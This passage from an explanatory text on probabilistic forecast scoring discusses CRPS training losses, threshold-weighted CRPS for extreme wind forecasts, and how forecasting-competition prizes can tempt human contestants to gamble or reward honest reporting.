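Training on CRPS therefore did not give the best CRPS at every lead time. The CRPS version also had too little spread, even though it trained for twice as long as the other two and had more parameters. AIFS ENS had too much spread and FGN had about the right amount, so in practice CRPS training doesn't consistently give too much or too little spread. ECMWF reports that its CRPS-trained model was more accurate than diffusion models. The choice of loss clearly matters, but these results don't separate its effect from those of the network's design, size and starting conditions.

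### Training for strong winds

A forecaster who cares mainly about extremes can train on threshold-weighted CRPS, which scores only the part of the distribution above a threshold. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, tried this on two-day wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations. They corrected an 18-member ensemble with statistical models rather than neural networks, turning its mean and spread into a normal or logistic distribution cut off at zero.

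With the threshold at the 90th percentile of wind speed, the weighted training improved the score above the threshold by about 1.3% on average, and by up to 2.5% in some groups of stations. Ordinary CRPS became 3.6% worse for the normal curve and 2.9% worse for the logistic one. At the 80th percentile, both the gain and the loss were smaller.

Both scores are proper, so a model that could represent the true distribution would not face this trade-off. But a simple curve can't fit both ordinary and strong winds perfectly, so the loss determines which it fits better.

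To keep ordinary CRPS from worsening as much, Wessel and colleagues trained on ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the weighted score. The normal model kept nearly all of its gain for strong winds, while its ordinary CRPS was only 1.6% worse. They also averaged the distributions from two separately trained models, which lets a forecaster change the balance between them without retraining. Both methods still need enough strong winds in the training data. Training on single stations brought little benefit because each had too few.

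Giving more weight to the cases in which strong winds occurred taught the model to predict strong winds too often, another example of the forecaster's dilemma. The model looked far more successful on test cases above the 90th percentile, where CRPS improved by 26%, but its Brier score for exceeding the threshold was 18% worse over all cases.

Wessel and colleagues also doubt that the proofs about undetectable tail errors matter much in practice. They drew 1,000 values from a mixture of a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed one. When they varied only the tail index, both ordinary and weighted CRPS recovered its true value. When they also varied the centre of the normal part, ordinary CRPS clearly identified only the centre, and weighted CRPS clearly identified only the tail index.

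### Why contestants gamble

The NEON Ecological Forecasting Challenge invites teams to forecast measurements from ecological field sites in the United States. It scores their ensembles with plain CRPS at each site and lead time, combines the results into an overall score and compares them with a simple baseline. A team gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. Because the scoring uses plain CRPS, a team can also improve its expected score by submitting many members, or well-spaced quantiles, instead of a few random draws.

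A contestant who cares only about finishing first has a different incentive. Suppose ten contestants forecast quantities that settle at +1 or −1, and all know that both outcomes are equally likely. Nine always give each outcome 50%. The table shows the tenth contestant's chance of winning, with ties broken at random.

| Tenth contestant's probability for +1 | Expected CRPS | One case | Ten cases | 100 cases |
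|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.500 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 51% | 0.5002 | 50% | 38% | 46% |
| 60% | 0.520 | 50% | 38% | 14% |
| 100% | 1.000 | 50% | 5.5% | Almost 0% |

Every dishonest report worsens the expected score, but some greatly improve the chance of first place. With more cases, large gambles become unattractive, but honesty is still not the best choice. The tenth contestant can differ from the rest by reporting just 51%, and then wins whenever more than half of the outcomes are +1.

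The identical rivals make this example extreme, but gambling can also help when scores vary. Suppose 100 contestants have independent total scores from N(0,1), so that each has a 1% chance of the lowest total. If one of them gambles in a way that doubles the standard deviation of their total but worsens its expected value by 0.5, their chance of winning rises to about 7%. Gambling helps here because, when only first place is rewarded, a terrible total is no worse than an average one.

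Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler found in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. The published forecasts can then look overconfident even if the forecasters' beliefs are well calibrated.

### Prizes that reward honesty

The simplest solution is to pay each contestant according to their own score, for example a fixed fee minus an amount proportional to their CRPS. Honest reporting then gives the highest expected payment. Adding a bonus based on the other contestants' average score doesn't change this, because a contestant's report doesn't affect the others' scores.

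A single prize can also be compatible with honesty if the organiser awards it by lottery. Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed such a method in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018). To apply it to CRPS, the organiser limits forecasts and outcomes to a fixed range and divides each score by the width of that range, so that it lies between 0 and 1. With n contestants, each one's chance of winning is

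(1/n) × (1 + average score of the others − own score).

These chances always add up to 1. Each contestant's chance falls linearly as their own CRPS rises, so they maximise it by minimising their expected CRPS. In the ten-person example, an honest contestant has a 10% chance of winning. One who reports 100% for +1 has an average chance of 7.5%, compared with 50% when the lowest score on a single case wins.

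The drawback is that luck strongly affects who wins. Even a contestant who knew the outcome in advance would have only a 12.5% chance of winning against nine honest rivals. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

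In this version, forecasters still do best by reporting honestly if information about one event doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the others. The steps of a single path usually don't meet this condition. An organiser could instead hold one lottery for each path, using a score of the whole path.

The method needs many events to identify the best forecaster. The contestant who always knows the outcome wins 12.5% of the lotteries on average, and each honest rival wins 9.7%. That contestant's expected lead over any one rival reaches 1.96 standard deviations only after about 1,100 independent events. Comparing the scores directly would reveal the difference after one event, but awarding the prize that way would bring back the incentive to gamble.
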